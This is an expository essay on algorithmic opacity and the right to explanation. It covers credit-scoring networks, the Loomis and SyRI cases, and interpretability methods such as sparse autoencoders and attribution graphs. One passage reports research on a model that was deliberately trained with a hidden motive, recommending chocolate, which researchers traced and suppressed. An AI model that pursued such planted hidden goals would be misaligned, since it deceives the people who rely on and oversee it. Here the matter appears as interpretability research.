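# The opacity of deep learning and the right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions

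## From a person's data to an automated decision

Banks, employers and public authorities often make decisions about people using computer programs that turn a person's data into a prediction, such as how likely she is to repay a loan. An algorithmic decision is one based wholly or partly on such a prediction. Some of these programs are deep neural networks, which compute their output through many intermediate stages, and nobody has given the values at those stages a meaning. An engineer can print out every number in such a network and still be unable to explain in ordinary terms why one applicant passed and another failed.

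Opacity means that someone with a stake in an output cannot find out how or why it was produced. Complexity is one cause, and secrecy is another, since a lender may decline to disclose its formula. The right to explanation is an affected person's legal or moral claim to be told why the decision came out as it did. Several legal systems now grant some version of it. What such a right could demand depends on what happens between the data and the decision. Everyday speech is imprecise about this, since "the algorithm turned her down" can refer to at least four different things.

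### Algorithm, model, score and decision

*Understanding algorithmic decision-making* (Castelluccia and Le Métayer, 2019), a study for the European Parliament, defines an algorithm as an unambiguous procedure for solving a problem or a class of problems. A programmer can write one by hand. In machine learning, one algorithm generates another from data, and the study calls the generated algorithm a model.

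A lender that uses machine learning has to account for two procedures, the training algorithm and the model it produces. The training algorithm runs over old loan files to produce the model, a formula that takes in a new applicant's data and returns a number. At many banks, the model then stays fixed until someone retrains it. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report in *AI's impact on banking* that European banking supervisors held workshops with 13 banks in 2025 and found none that let a model keep learning after deployment, though they warn against generalising from so small a sample.

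The model returns a number, called the score. An institution makes the decision when it acts on that score, usually by comparing it with a cut-off. In German consumer credit, different companies often handle the two steps: a credit agency calculates the score, and the bank or phone company sets the threshold that determines whether there will be a contract, according to *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring* by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv). *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, instead uses "decision" for the output of the procedure itself. This shorthand is convenient, but it hides the institution's choice, which could have been different with the same score.

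A human may or may not be involved in the decision. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the annex to the supervisors' findings, reports that credit-scoring models mostly support decisions by staff. The exception is small retail loans, which banks automate "sometimes" according to one slide and "often" according to another. Banks also differ on what having a human in the loop means. At some of them, the human only explains the credit decision to customers who ask. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that even an employee who formally makes the decision may lack the time or skill to do more than rubber-stamp the computer's recommendation, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

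Each case involves three parties. The decision subject is the person the decision is about. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model to decide about her, and the developer is whoever built or trained it (the EU's AI Act says "provider"). A bank can be both deployer and developer, and most of the banks in the ECB workshops had built their credit models in-house. Other firms use models from outside suppliers. In a survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, based on self-reports from about 100 firms, 53% of the systems that matter most to financial firms used third-party AI, as Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. Only 24% of firms said they understood their third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances, according to a Chinese news report on the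 same survey, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). A deployer that does not understand its own system is poorly placed to explain it to others.

### A network small enough to work by hand

A neural network is a model that passes its inputs through layers of simple calculations. Each calculation multiplies some numbers by fixed factors, called weights, then adds up the results and passes the sum on. A hidden layer is any layer between the input and the output.

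Take an invented lender whose network has two inputs, the applicant's yearly income $x_1$ and her existing debt $x_2$, both in units of €10,000. It has one hidden layer with two values in it:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2 - 0.5)$$

$$h_2 = \max(0,\; 2x_2 - x_1)$$

$$\text{score} = 2h_1 - h_2$$

The expression max(0, …) means "keep the result if it is positive; otherwise, use zero". The lender approves the loan if the score is 1.5 or more.

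An applicant earns €30,000 and owes €20,000, so $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$. Engineers call the run from inputs to output a forward pass, and hers goes like this:

- $h_1 = \max(0,\; 3 - 2 - 0.5) = 0.5$
- $h_2 = \max(0,\; 4 - 3) = 1$
- score $= 2 \times 0.5 - 1 = 0$

Her score of zero is below the lender's cut-off of 1.5, so the lender refuses her. Anyone can check each step by hand. The cut-off is not part of the network, so a lender with a low enough cut-off could approve her using the same model and score.

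The network contains no labels for what $h_1$ and $h_2$ mean, and the score can be calculated without any. A reader looking at the formulas afterwards could interpret $h_1$ as income left over after debt, less a safety margin, and $h_2$ as a warning that debt exceeds half of income. Both interpretations fit the formulas, but the score would be calculated in the same way if the two values were harder to describe.

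The max operation looks like a technicality, yet it separates this network from an ordinary points system. Remove it, and the three lines collapse into one:

$$\text{score} = 3x_1 - 4x_2 - 1$$

This formula adds three points for each €10,000 of income, subtracts four for each €10,000 of debt, and subtracts one more, so it is simple enough to print on a leaflet. It gives the refused applicant the correct score, 9 − 8 − 1 = 0, because both of her hidden values are positive. But it gives 7 to someone who earns €40,000 and owes €10,000, while the network gives 5, because that person's $h_2$ would be negative and the max operation sets it to zero. The leaflet would therefore be wrong about some applicants. The effect of a euro of debt on the network's score depends on the rest of the file, and this flexibility is a large part of why lenders value such models.

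### How training sets the weights

The weights above are round numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic short. A real lender would get them through what Castelluccia and Le Métayer call supervised learning, in which the training algorithm works on past cases labelled with their known outcomes.

Suppose the network is trained to score repaid loans 2 and defaulted loans 0. The records of past loans include a borrower who had the same figures as the refused applicant and repaid. The network gives him 0, so it is off by 2. A common measure of error squares this difference, giving 4.

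The next step is to work out how the error would respond to a slight change in each weight. Raising the weight on $h_1$ from 2 to 2.1 raises this borrower's score to 0.05. Raising the weight on $h_2$ by the same amount, from −1 to −0.9, raises the score to 0.1, twice as far, because his $h_2$ was 1 and his $h_1$ only 0.5. The gradient lists how sensitive the error is to each weight. Training then shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and shifts the more sensitive weights further. One such adjustment might change 2 to 2.1 and −1 to −0.8, which would raise the borrower's score to 0.25 and reduce the squared error from 4 to about 3.1.

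Training adjusts the weights inside $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the same way, calculating backwards from the score through the hidden layer. The next file may then shift the weights in the opposite direction. After many files and many small adjustments, the error stops falling and the developer freezes the weights. Nobody specified at any step what $h_1$ should represent. It came to track something in the data because doing so reduced the error on old cases.

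People choose the outcome a model predicts and the past cases it learns from, though they don't choose the individual weights. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of an employer that wants a model to find good employees and must first decide whether "good" means selling the most or never being late. The second definition may count against people who live far from work because they are poor. He also describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications, using its own earlier admissions decisions as examples. The staff who made those decisions were biased against women and people with an immigrant background. The program reproduced their bias, and could have done so with a very low error when measured against the old decisions.

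### From nine weights to a billion

The loan network has nine adjustable numbers, including the added constants, and two of them happen to be zero. "Deep" learning means training networks with many hidden layers, and the networks that financial firms now train on customers' transactions are much larger than the loan network.

Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, provides the clearest published example of one in use. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti et al., 2025) describes a network that reads the amount, date and text of each of a customer's transactions in nearly raw form. The researchers tested versions with 24 million and 330 million weights, both with 24 layers. In the larger one, the hidden layers represent each fragment of a transaction with 1,024 numbers, whereas the toy network uses two for the whole applicant. The training data had 203 million rows. The label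 recorded whether the customer was 65 days late on a payment six months later, a definition that someone had to choose. Training adjusted the weights to reduce the error, as described above.

Revolut, a financial app company based in London, has worked on a larger scale. Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) trained the networks in *PRAGMA*, which have up to a billion weights, on 24 billion events from 26 million user records, including card payments and taps in the app. The largest network has 72 layers in three blocks. They tested it on credit scoring and other tasks, but they report tests on stored data and do not say that Revolut uses the results to decide on loans.

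These networks only multiply, add and apply simple functions similar in purpose to the max operation, so a person could in principle check every step. But at one multiplication a second, using each of a billion weights just once would take more than thirty years. The person would then have a correct score and a huge number of unlabeled intermediate values.

### Which decisions rest on which models

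It would be wrong to conclude that deep networks now decide most loan applications. The picture is mixed, even within finance.

Braithwaite and colleagues report that Nubank uses its network in credit decisions for over 100 million people, every customer in one of the bank's markets. The network replaced a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the results of a long series of small yes-or-no flowcharts built during training. The older model worked from 291 prepared features, such as average spending or a credit bureau's score, and Braithwaite and colleagues call pipelines of this type "relatively interpretable". The new network improved the ranking of risky and safe borrowers by 1.25% on a standard measure, which they put at three times the gain from a typical successful upgrade.

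Singh and colleagues found that most of the European banks in the supervisors' workshops used tree-based models for credit scoring and kept neural networks mainly for detecting fraud. None of the banks reported using generative AI to score borrowers. Surveys that count "AI" as a single category don't show this difference. Fraud detection (58%) and credit risk modelling (54%) are the leading risk and compliance uses in Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, but those percentages could cover anything from deep networks to small sets of decision trees.

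SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, has simplified its credit score. The new score runs from 100 to 999 and is the sum of points for twelve criteria. According to the law firm PwC Legal, these criteria replace about 250 data points, and a consumer with no record of payment problems gets 264 points for that alone. SCHUFA's chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, ruled out complex AI models because they would bring a further "loss of explainability", as heise online's *NextGen Scoring* reported while the score was still in planning. The designers also removed most of the interactions between factors, which are what the max operation adds to the loan network. Fresher data alone would have made the predictions considerably more accurate, but the simplifications cancelled out that gain.

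SCHUFA's older scores are still in use. The agency said in *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* that about 25% of its corporate score customers were already using the new score, and it expected about half to be using it by the end of 2026. Across its scoring, SCHUFA uses both gradient-boosted trees and logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability.

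The evidence is thinner outside finance. In 2018, Zuiderveen Borgesius listed job applications, unemployment benefits, housing assistance and predictive policing as areas where organisations can use AI, but a list of possible uses does not show how many authorities run neural networks today. Some of the best-known disputes do not clearly involve neural networks. COMPAS, which some US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, calculates its estimate from questionnaire answers, using a formula that its maker keeps secret.

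A simple formula does not guarantee that the people it scores will be satisfied. vzbv (2026) collected complaints about the new SCHUFA score, including one from a consumer in Bavaria whose rating had dropped to "good" although their finances had not visibly got worse. The consumer called the drop neither transparent nor justified, so being able to add up the points behind the score was evidently not what they wanted.

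The woman with €30,000 of income and €20,000 of debt is in a similar position. Her lender hides nothing, and its network consists of only three formulas. It could send her all three, correctly filled in with her own figures. She would then know that her $h_2$ was 1 and that this lowered her score by one point. She would not know what $h_2$ represents, because nobody ever decided that, and she might fairly reply that the formulas don't answer her question of why she was refused.

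## Three kinds of opacity

The lender's three formulas did not help the refused applicant understand the decision, but they might satisfy a bank examiner. The examiner can use them to work out in a minute whether €5,000 less debt would have changed the outcome.

Opacity is therefore best defined as a relation between a system, a person and a question. A system is opaque to a person with respect to a question if she cannot find out the answer. The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave a similar definition in 2009, which Creel discusses in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. He defined a process as opaque to a person at a particular time if she does not know everything relevant about it at that time. Other writers treat opacity as a property of the system. Chesterman (2020) defines it in *Through a Glass, Darkly* as the quality of being difficult to understand or explain. Greif observes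 in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that the word can refer either to AI systems or to the situation of the people trying to understand them.

Nobody can check the claim that a system "is a black box" without knowing who cannot understand it and what about it they cannot understand. An applicant may be unable to obtain the model's weights, her lawyer may be unable to follow them, and the developer's own engineers may be unable to say what they mean. These are separate obstacles, and removing one does not remove the others.

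### Secrecy, illiteracy and mismatch

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) gives the standard division of opacity into three kinds, which arise from secrecy, technical illiteracy, and a mismatch between how machines optimise and how people reason.

Secrecy is the simplest kind of opacity. A company or public authority knows how its system works and keeps this to itself, perhaps to hold off competitors or to stop people cheating. Disclosure removes this opacity, and it need not be public, since a court can order the developer to show the files to an expert in confidence.

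Technical illiteracy makes a system opaque to people who have access to the information but lack the training to read it. Most people affected by algorithmic decisions could not understand a page of code. Education would help in the long run. An expert who reads the code for them would help sooner, though someone has to pay the expert.

Burrell describes a mismatch between optimisation in "high-dimensionality" (many numbers varying at once) and the demands of human-scale reasoning. This mismatch would remain even if the system were disclosed and people were taught the technical skills to read it, because nothing in a network's training favours steps that a person would recognise as reasons. Removing it would require either new science that translates the network's calculations into terms people use, or a simpler model in place of the network.

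Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, divides opacity into proprietary, complex and natural kinds. Proprietary opacity is what Burrell calls secrecy, and Chesterman would deal with it by court order. Natural opacity is roughly the mismatch she describes. His example is AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with strategies its programmers could not explain.

The two schemes differ in their second kind of opacity. Burrell's is illiteracy, the reader's lack of technical skill, whereas Chesterman's is the complexity of software that only specialists can understand, often because many contributors have added to it over the years. Even a competent programmer can spend weeks failing to understand a large benefits system. Teaching claimants to code would not help in that case, but an expert with enough time could still work out how the system operates. In practice,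 then, the decision subject needs an expert's help under both schemes.

Chesterman also offers a remedy for natural opacity that Burrell's scheme does not. If nobody can find a new form of explanation, society can accept unexplained decisions or keep machines out of such decisions. He thinks acceptance is reasonable in medicine, where a trial can show that a drug works before anyone knows how, but much less reasonable for court judgments, whose legitimacy depends partly on the reasoning behind them.

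*Data Privacy, Human Rights, and Algorithmic Opacity*, a note in the California Law Review, divides the subject differently, into technical opacity, legal opacity and "managerial invisibility", which means that outsiders cannot learn how a firm supervises its systems or manages their risks. This last kind is also secrecy, though about more than the firm's formula, and disclosure cures it too.

### What a skilled reader can still miss

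Creel sets aside secrecy and technical illiteracy and distinguishes three kinds of transparency that even skilled people with full access to a system can lack. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a single run, with particular data on a particular machine. She argues that a person can have any one of these without the other two.

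An example at the level of code comes from cosmology, where comparing the results of two standard software packages for computing the same function exposed coding errors that the field had not known about. For the level of the run, Creel gives the example of balloon-borne telescopes, where cosmic rays can corrupt stored data in ways that reading the program would not reveal.

The equivalent in lending is probably more common. The model and the code are sound, but the applicant's file includes somebody else's debt. She can discover this without knowing anything about hidden layers. The problem in Creel's example from public life is harder to detect, because one has to know how the police collected the data. Scores that predict reoffending often draw on past arrests, and in a country where police arrest some racial groups more readily for the same conduct, the arrest data carry that bias into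 the score.

Creel concludes that a deep network lacks functional transparency, because there is no account of how the trained network arrives at its result and how much each part contributes. An engineer with the weights and the input can still follow the response of each unit, layer by layer, and predict the output. The engineer also understands the training algorithm well. Hand-written software can lack functional transparency too. Climate modellers patch their programs with fixes that work for no principled reason, and after enough patches it becomes unclear what algorithm the program follows.

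### *State v. Loomis*

In February 2013, someone fired a shotgun at a house in La Crosse, Wisconsin, and police caught Eric Loomis after a car chase. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included an assessment from COMPAS, which scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from one to ten on three scales. It rated Loomis high risk on all three. The judge cited this, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, in ruling out probation. The sentences included six years of confinement.

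Loomis asked for a new hearing, and the case reached the Wisconsin Supreme Court as *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treated the tool as a trade secret and would not disclose how it weighed the answers. Loomis argued that this violated his constitutional right to be sentenced on accurate information, because he could not test the score. The court ruled against him 7–0, with two concurring opinions (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing*, 2016).

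The judges thought Loomis could test the score well enough. His report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including twelve previous arrests, and he could check each answer. He could also argue from other evidence that the score was wrong. The sentencing judge had seen the same report as Loomis and said he would have imposed the same sentence without it.

COMPAS was thus opaque to Loomis in some respects but not in others. He could find out whether Northpointe had the right facts about him, but not how twelve arrests affected his score. A defence expert also pointed out that the sentencing court did not know what population COMPAS had compared Loomis with, or even whether that population came from Wisconsin.

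The Wisconsin Supreme Court did limit the use of COMPAS scores, ruling that a score may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. Any report with a score must also include a warning to the judge that Northpointe has withheld how it weights the factors, that nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, that some studies question the tool's treatment of minority offenders, and that such tools need constant monitoring. The warning doesn't reveal the weighting, so the score remains opaque to the judge.

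In Burrell's terms this was secrecy. Northpointe had the formula and could have disclosed it, if necessary to an expert under a confidentiality order. Defence lawyers might have struggled to understand it, but courts routinely hire experts for that. Loomis objected that he was not allowed to see the formula, not that it was beyond human understanding.

### SyRI

The Dutch government used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or system risk indication) to look for benefit and tax fraud. It linked files from different public bodies, covering up to 17 categories of data, and compared them against a risk model. A match could lead to a risk report on a person, which stayed in a register for up to two years. The law did not require anyone to tell the person about the report. This is close to what the California note calls managerial invisibility, since someone who does not know that a report exists has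 no reason to ask what is in it.

Claimants led by NJCM, a Dutch lawyers' human rights organisation, sued the state, alleging that SyRI used deep learning. The state replied that SyRI only compared existing facts using "a simple decision tree". The Hague District Court (2020) could not determine who was right, because the state had disclosed neither the risk model nor its indicators and had given the judges nothing else they could verify. The state argued that citizens might adjust their behaviour if it disclosed them, and the judges called the non-disclosure a deliberate choice. The state also withheld the exact data, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*.

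The secrecy therefore hid which other kind of opacity lay behind it, because a court that may not inspect a model cannot tell whether it is a one-page decision tree or a network with a billion weights. The judges noted that the wording of the law allowed deep learning, but they assumed, based on what ministers had told parliament, that SyRI was not using it at the time. The court still struck down the legislation because it breached the right to respect for private life, as The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) announced.

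The claimants did make one argument about mismatch, based on an opinion by the advisory division of the Council of State, which reviews Dutch legislation. The division warned that the user of a self-learning system does not understand why the system finds a link, and that an authority relying on such a system cannot properly justify its decisions. That would be a serious objection to using deep networks in government, but the court worked on the assumption that SyRI was not a deep network.

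Writers on AI nonetheless cite these cases. Chesterman opens his article with *Loomis*, and Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, mentions COMPAS while discussing why large models are hard to explain. The cases support these discussions only indirectly, but they show what it is like to face a score that nobody will explain. The courts reacted in opposite ways, Wisconsin's with warnings and The Hague's by rejecting the legislation. A judge faced with an unreadable network might reason from either case.

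The analogy is imperfect because in both cases somebody had the missing information and chose not to share it. A judge can order a company to disclose a formula but can't obtain an explanation that nobody has. A government that published every weight of its network could fairly answer the criticism in the SyRI judgment by saying that it had withheld nothing.

### A network published in full

Suppose a ministry does exactly that, replacing SyRI with an open-weight deep network, whose weights anyone can download. It also publishes the training data and everything else that many developers of open-weight models withhold, so secrecy is no longer an obstacle. The court appoints engineers, so technical illiteracy isn't one either.

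The engineers can put a citizen's file through the network and confirm that the ministry reported her score correctly. If the judge asks them why the citizen scored so high, they can only point to thousands of unlabeled intermediate values. Tran writes that even full access to the weights may not reveal the causal pathways behind a given output. The mismatch alone causes this opacity, since the engineers have both access to the network and technical expertise.

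Even so, the engineers could tell the judge much that the court in The Hague never learned. They could identify the type of model and the outcome the ministry had trained it to predict. They could run it on thousands of invented citizens who differed only in where they lived. With records of past investigations, they could compare how often it flagged innocent people in different groups. The published network is less opaque than COMPAS was in 2016 for most of the questions a regulator would ask, but it may be no improvement for a citizen who wants to know why it flagged her.

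### Opacity as an excuse

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, think the debate has paid too much attention to unreadable models. They argue that technical opacity is "often overstated" and that it suits decision-makers who would prefer to avoid scrutiny. A principal-agent problem arises when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who knows more and has interests of its own, as when a car owner relies on a mechanic. Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal, and developers and deployers as its agents. An agent whose system is biased or carelessly built has an incentive to say that nobody can usefully inspect it.

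They examine three justifications for opacity. One is gaming, the state's reason in SyRI. They hold that disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only if four conditions are met together:

- the system relies on imperfect stand-ins for what it is meant to measure;
- the disclosure concerns traits that people can change;
- changing them is worth the cost;
- the change improves a person's score without making her any more deserving of the better decision.

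Most of the COMPAS score fails the second condition, because it rests largely on criminal history and a defendant cannot undo an arrest. Nobody outside the state could apply the test to SyRI, because its indicators were secret. This supports the principal-agent argument, since the state benefited from the claim about gaming and was also the only party able to check it.

The second justification is trade secrecy, which Cofone and Strandburg accept only so far as a developer needs it to recover its investment. A government that builds its own tool, or commissions one under contract, has already paid for the innovation. Their argument is weaker against a tool sold off the shelf to several buyers, as COMPAS, which other states also used, appears to be. For such tools they would favour partial or staged disclosure over a blanket right to withhold information. EU law has its own rules for striking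 this balance.

They argue that the decision-maker chooses the model, and so chooses how technically opaque it is. They add that using a more explainable model often reduces performance only slightly, and that the decision-maker can still disclose useful information about an unreadable model, such as its objectives and training data.

In consumer credit, SCHUFA chose a table of points and Nubank chose a deep network, and the difference in performance was not trivial in either case. Cofone and Strandburg say that the loss varies, so the claim that the loss is "often small" is a reason to make a deployer prove its case, but it does not show that the case will fail.

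The rival view is that large models are opaque by nature. Tran attributes this to their mathematical complexity and says opacity is "not merely a product of secrecy". As models grow, the path from input to output spreads over so many interacting parts that no simple causal explanation fits. Some of Tran's supporting claims are too strong for systems that score people. Tran says modern machine learning's predictions can't be reproduced because models sample their outputs at random. This describes a chatbot, but a credit-scoring network with fixed weights gives the same applicant the same score every time. Tran also cites image classifiers that mistook huskies for wolves when there was snow in the background, which is an odd example of impenetrability because researchers found the cause.

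These objections do not refute Tran's central claim. Cofone and Strandburg show that a deployer can often avoid an unreadable model, and that the public can learn a lot about one without reading it. Tran's claim concerns what happens after the deployer has chosen such a model. Tran also agrees that commercial incentives matter as much as complexity, since firms reward speed and performance more than ease of understanding.

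The accounts differ in what they offer the person the decision affects. Cofone and Strandburg would begin with a system's error profile, that is, how often it errs, in which direction and for which groups. A lopsided profile would create a presumption in favour of more disclosure, though the decision-maker could rebut that presumption. This is a sensible way for the public to supervise its agents, and it doesn't require anyone to interpret a hidden layer, but it would not have told Loomis how his twelve arrests affected his score.

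Calling a system a black box can also lead lawmakers to choose the wrong remedy. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, warn that once lawmakers accept the label, they ask developers for explanations instead of disclosure. The developer then decides what the explanation contains, and outsiders cannot check it against the undisclosed system. They cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a tax authority's algorithm disproportionately flagged citizens with a migration background. When some victims tried to challenge it, officials told them that they could not access the algorithm's inputs. An agency that keeps records can retrieve a person's inputs without any advance in the science of neural networks.

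A deployer that invokes technical opacity should therefore have to show that it has disclosed what it can and that a simpler model would perform appreciably worse. Some deployers will be able to show this. A network that processes raw transactions or free text may find patterns that no table of twelve criteria can capture, and the applicant's question can then be answered only if someone can work out what the hidden layers are doing.

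## Why hidden layers are hard to trace

The developer of such a network has every weight and every intermediate value. Yet the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's site about the inner workings of large language models, says that "nobody really knows how they work internally". These models, which include Anthropic's Claude family, are deep networks that continue a text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Most research on tracing hidden layers has used them rather than the networks that score borrowers.

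The numbers in the hidden layers are hard for the developer to interpret. Suppose the 417th value in the ninth layer was 0.62. To use that fact, she would have to know what 0.62 stands for and how it affected the later layers.

### Units without a single meaning

Researchers call each value in a hidden layer a unit, or a neuron. If every unit stood for one concept, tracing would be fairly easy, because someone could label the units once and then use the labels to trace any decision. Early researchers looked for units like that and mostly failed to find them. *The Story So Far*, a survey of the field on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a schematic example of what they found instead. Units 1 and 2 active together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". In this kind of distributed representation, a concept corresponds to a pattern across several units, so unit 1 on its own means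 nothing in particular.

A unit that helps represent unrelated concepts is called polysemantic. A well-known example, in an image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes as a network representing more concepts than it has neurons, and so spreading each concept across many neurons.

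Two units are enough to show how this works. Imagine a lender's network that would benefit from keeping track of three facts about an applicant, but has a hidden layer with only two units. Training might arrive at this arrangement:

| Fact in the file | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling payments | 1 | 0 |
| Recent pay rise | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Recent house move | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Drawn as arrows on a page, the three rows point 120 degrees apart, which is as far apart as three arrows can get. A later layer can test for a fact by multiplying the two units by that fact's two numbers, adding the results and replacing anything negative with zero. For an applicant with only a pay rise, the units are −0.5 and 0.87, and the tests come out as follows:

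- pay rise: (−0.5 × −0.5) + (0.87 × 0.87) ≈ 1
- gambling: (−0.5 × 1) + (0.87 × 0) = −0.5, which becomes 0
- house move: (−0.5 × −0.5) + (0.87 × −0.87) ≈ −0.5, which becomes 0

So two units can represent three facts without confusion, provided only one is true of any applicant. If the applicant has also moved house, the values for the two facts add up to −1 and 0, and both facts register at half strength. If all three facts are true of her, the values cancel to 0 and 0, the same as if none were true.

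Suppose a network has two units to represent three facts: gambling, pay rises and house moves. Each fact occurs in 1% of files, independently of the others. If gambling and pay rises each get their own unit, the network has no room for house moves and misses them in one file in a hundred. If all three facts share the two units, the network goes wrong only when at least two of them occur in the same file, which happens in about three files in ten thousand. Training will therefore tend to produce the shared arrangement, which is harder to read.

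The developer could easily decode these two units if she had the table, but training produces only weights. A layer of 1,024 units, like those in the larger of Nubank's networks, can have at most 1,024 directions at right angles to each other, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles, and any of them could represent something.

Cammarata disputes this account in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread the standard evidence for superposition, including an example he helped find in 2019. He blames the muddled units in early image networks on design faults and weak tools. In his view, a unit usually develops by branching from one meaning into related ones. One unit that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which looks unrelated to "iy" without the middle step.

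A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret about 1.7% of a language model's neurons by its most generous measure. He now estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a recent open-weight language model, roughly 90% of neuron responses have one main job and only 2–4% remain unexplained. He calls this a working hypothesis based on preliminary audits, and the percentage depends on how one defines "one job", so it is too early to reject the superposition hypothesis. If he is right, labelling units will take much less work than most of the field expected.

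### Many routes to one output

Even if every unit were labelled, the developer would still not know which ones mattered in a given case. Even in the nine-weight loan network, the effect of a euro of debt depended on the rest of the file. In a network with 24 layers of 1,024 units, where every unit feeds all the units in the next layer, there are $1{,}024^{24}$, or about $10^{72}$, separate routes from the first layer to the last. Most of them have almost no effect on any one run, but the developer cannot tell in advance which ones.

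Several routes usually contribute to a model's output at once. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They found a two-step route, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. They found such parallel routes for almost every prompt (the text a user gives the model) they tried.

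Ranking the routes by strength doesn't show which of them the output depended on. Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model that researchers had trained to have odd habits, such as recommending chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. Asked for the best soup ingredient in one word, the model answered "Chocolate". The route through the motive planted in training was weak, and routes from recipes in general pushed more strongly towards the same answer. But when Lindsey and colleagues steered the model against the weak route, the answer changed to "vegetables".

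Training does not discourage such tangles, because the error depends only on the final output. Readable units can still appear as a by-product. Cammarata retrained an old image network with standard design improvements, keeping its size and data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were now easy to interpret. Those improvements were meant to help deep layers learn. A later improvement could just as well make the layers harder to read, and the error would not reflect this.

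### Sparse dictionaries

Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps that people can understand, is a young field. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) surveys its unsolved problems, with contributors from more than a dozen institutions, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and MIT.

Its best-known tool tries to recover the missing table of directions. Researchers run a large amount of text through the network and record a layer's values, called activations. They then train a second, smaller network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each set of activations $h$ as a much longer list $z$ that consists almost entirely of zeros, and to rebuild the original from that list. In its simplest form:

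$$z = \max(0,\; W_{\text{in}}\,h) \qquad\quad \hat{h} = W_{\text{out}}\,z$$

$$\text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first part of the loss penalises a poor reconstruction $\hat{h}$. The second penalises every non-zero entry in the list, and the researchers set the strength of this penalty with $\lambda$. The result works like a dictionary in which a few entries are enough to describe the network at any one moment. Researchers call each entry a feature, meaning a pattern inside the network rather than an input such as income.

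A dictionary with three entries would convert the values of the lender's two units, −0.5 and 0.87, into the list 0, 1, 0. Anyone who had labelled the middle entry could read that list as "pay rise". The dictionary would be less accurate for the applicant who had also moved house. It would give the list 0, 0.5, 0.5, which converts back to −0.5 and 0, while the true values were −1 and 0.

Researchers name an entry by looking at the texts that activate it most. A dictionary can have millions of entries, too many to label by hand, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, a paper from EleutherAI, uses language models to write and score the labels.

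The first results, in 2023, caused great excitement, but much of it had faded by 2025. *The Story So Far* reports that different teams mapped the same model and got different dictionaries. A feature that seemed to mean "God" also responded to vaguely awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no visible connection. When researchers tried the dictionaries on practical tasks such as detecting lies, simpler methods generally did better. The dictionaries also left out information that the models evidently used. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with the dictionary's version typically made a language model predict text as poorly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

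### Attribution graphs

A dictionary lists what is active at one layer. An attribution graph is a diagram of how the active features affected each other and the output on one particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build one like this:

1. They train a replacement for the parts of the network that do most of the calculation within each layer. It must reproduce those parts' outputs using sparse features. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
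2. They run a prompt through the original model. Wherever the replacement's values differ from the original's, they add an "error node" to make up the difference. They also hold fixed the model's attention pattern, which governs how information moves from one word's position to another's.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one, by multiplying the feature's activity by the weight of the connection. If a "Texas" feature had an activity of 2 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature had a weight of 0.3, it would contribute 0.6. Because everything else is fixed, the contributions to a feature add up exactly to its total input.
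4. They prune the graph, which can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Their usual settings remove about nine nodes in ten and give up about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain.
5. They group related features by hand and name the groups.
6. They return to the original model, suppress or boost a group, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

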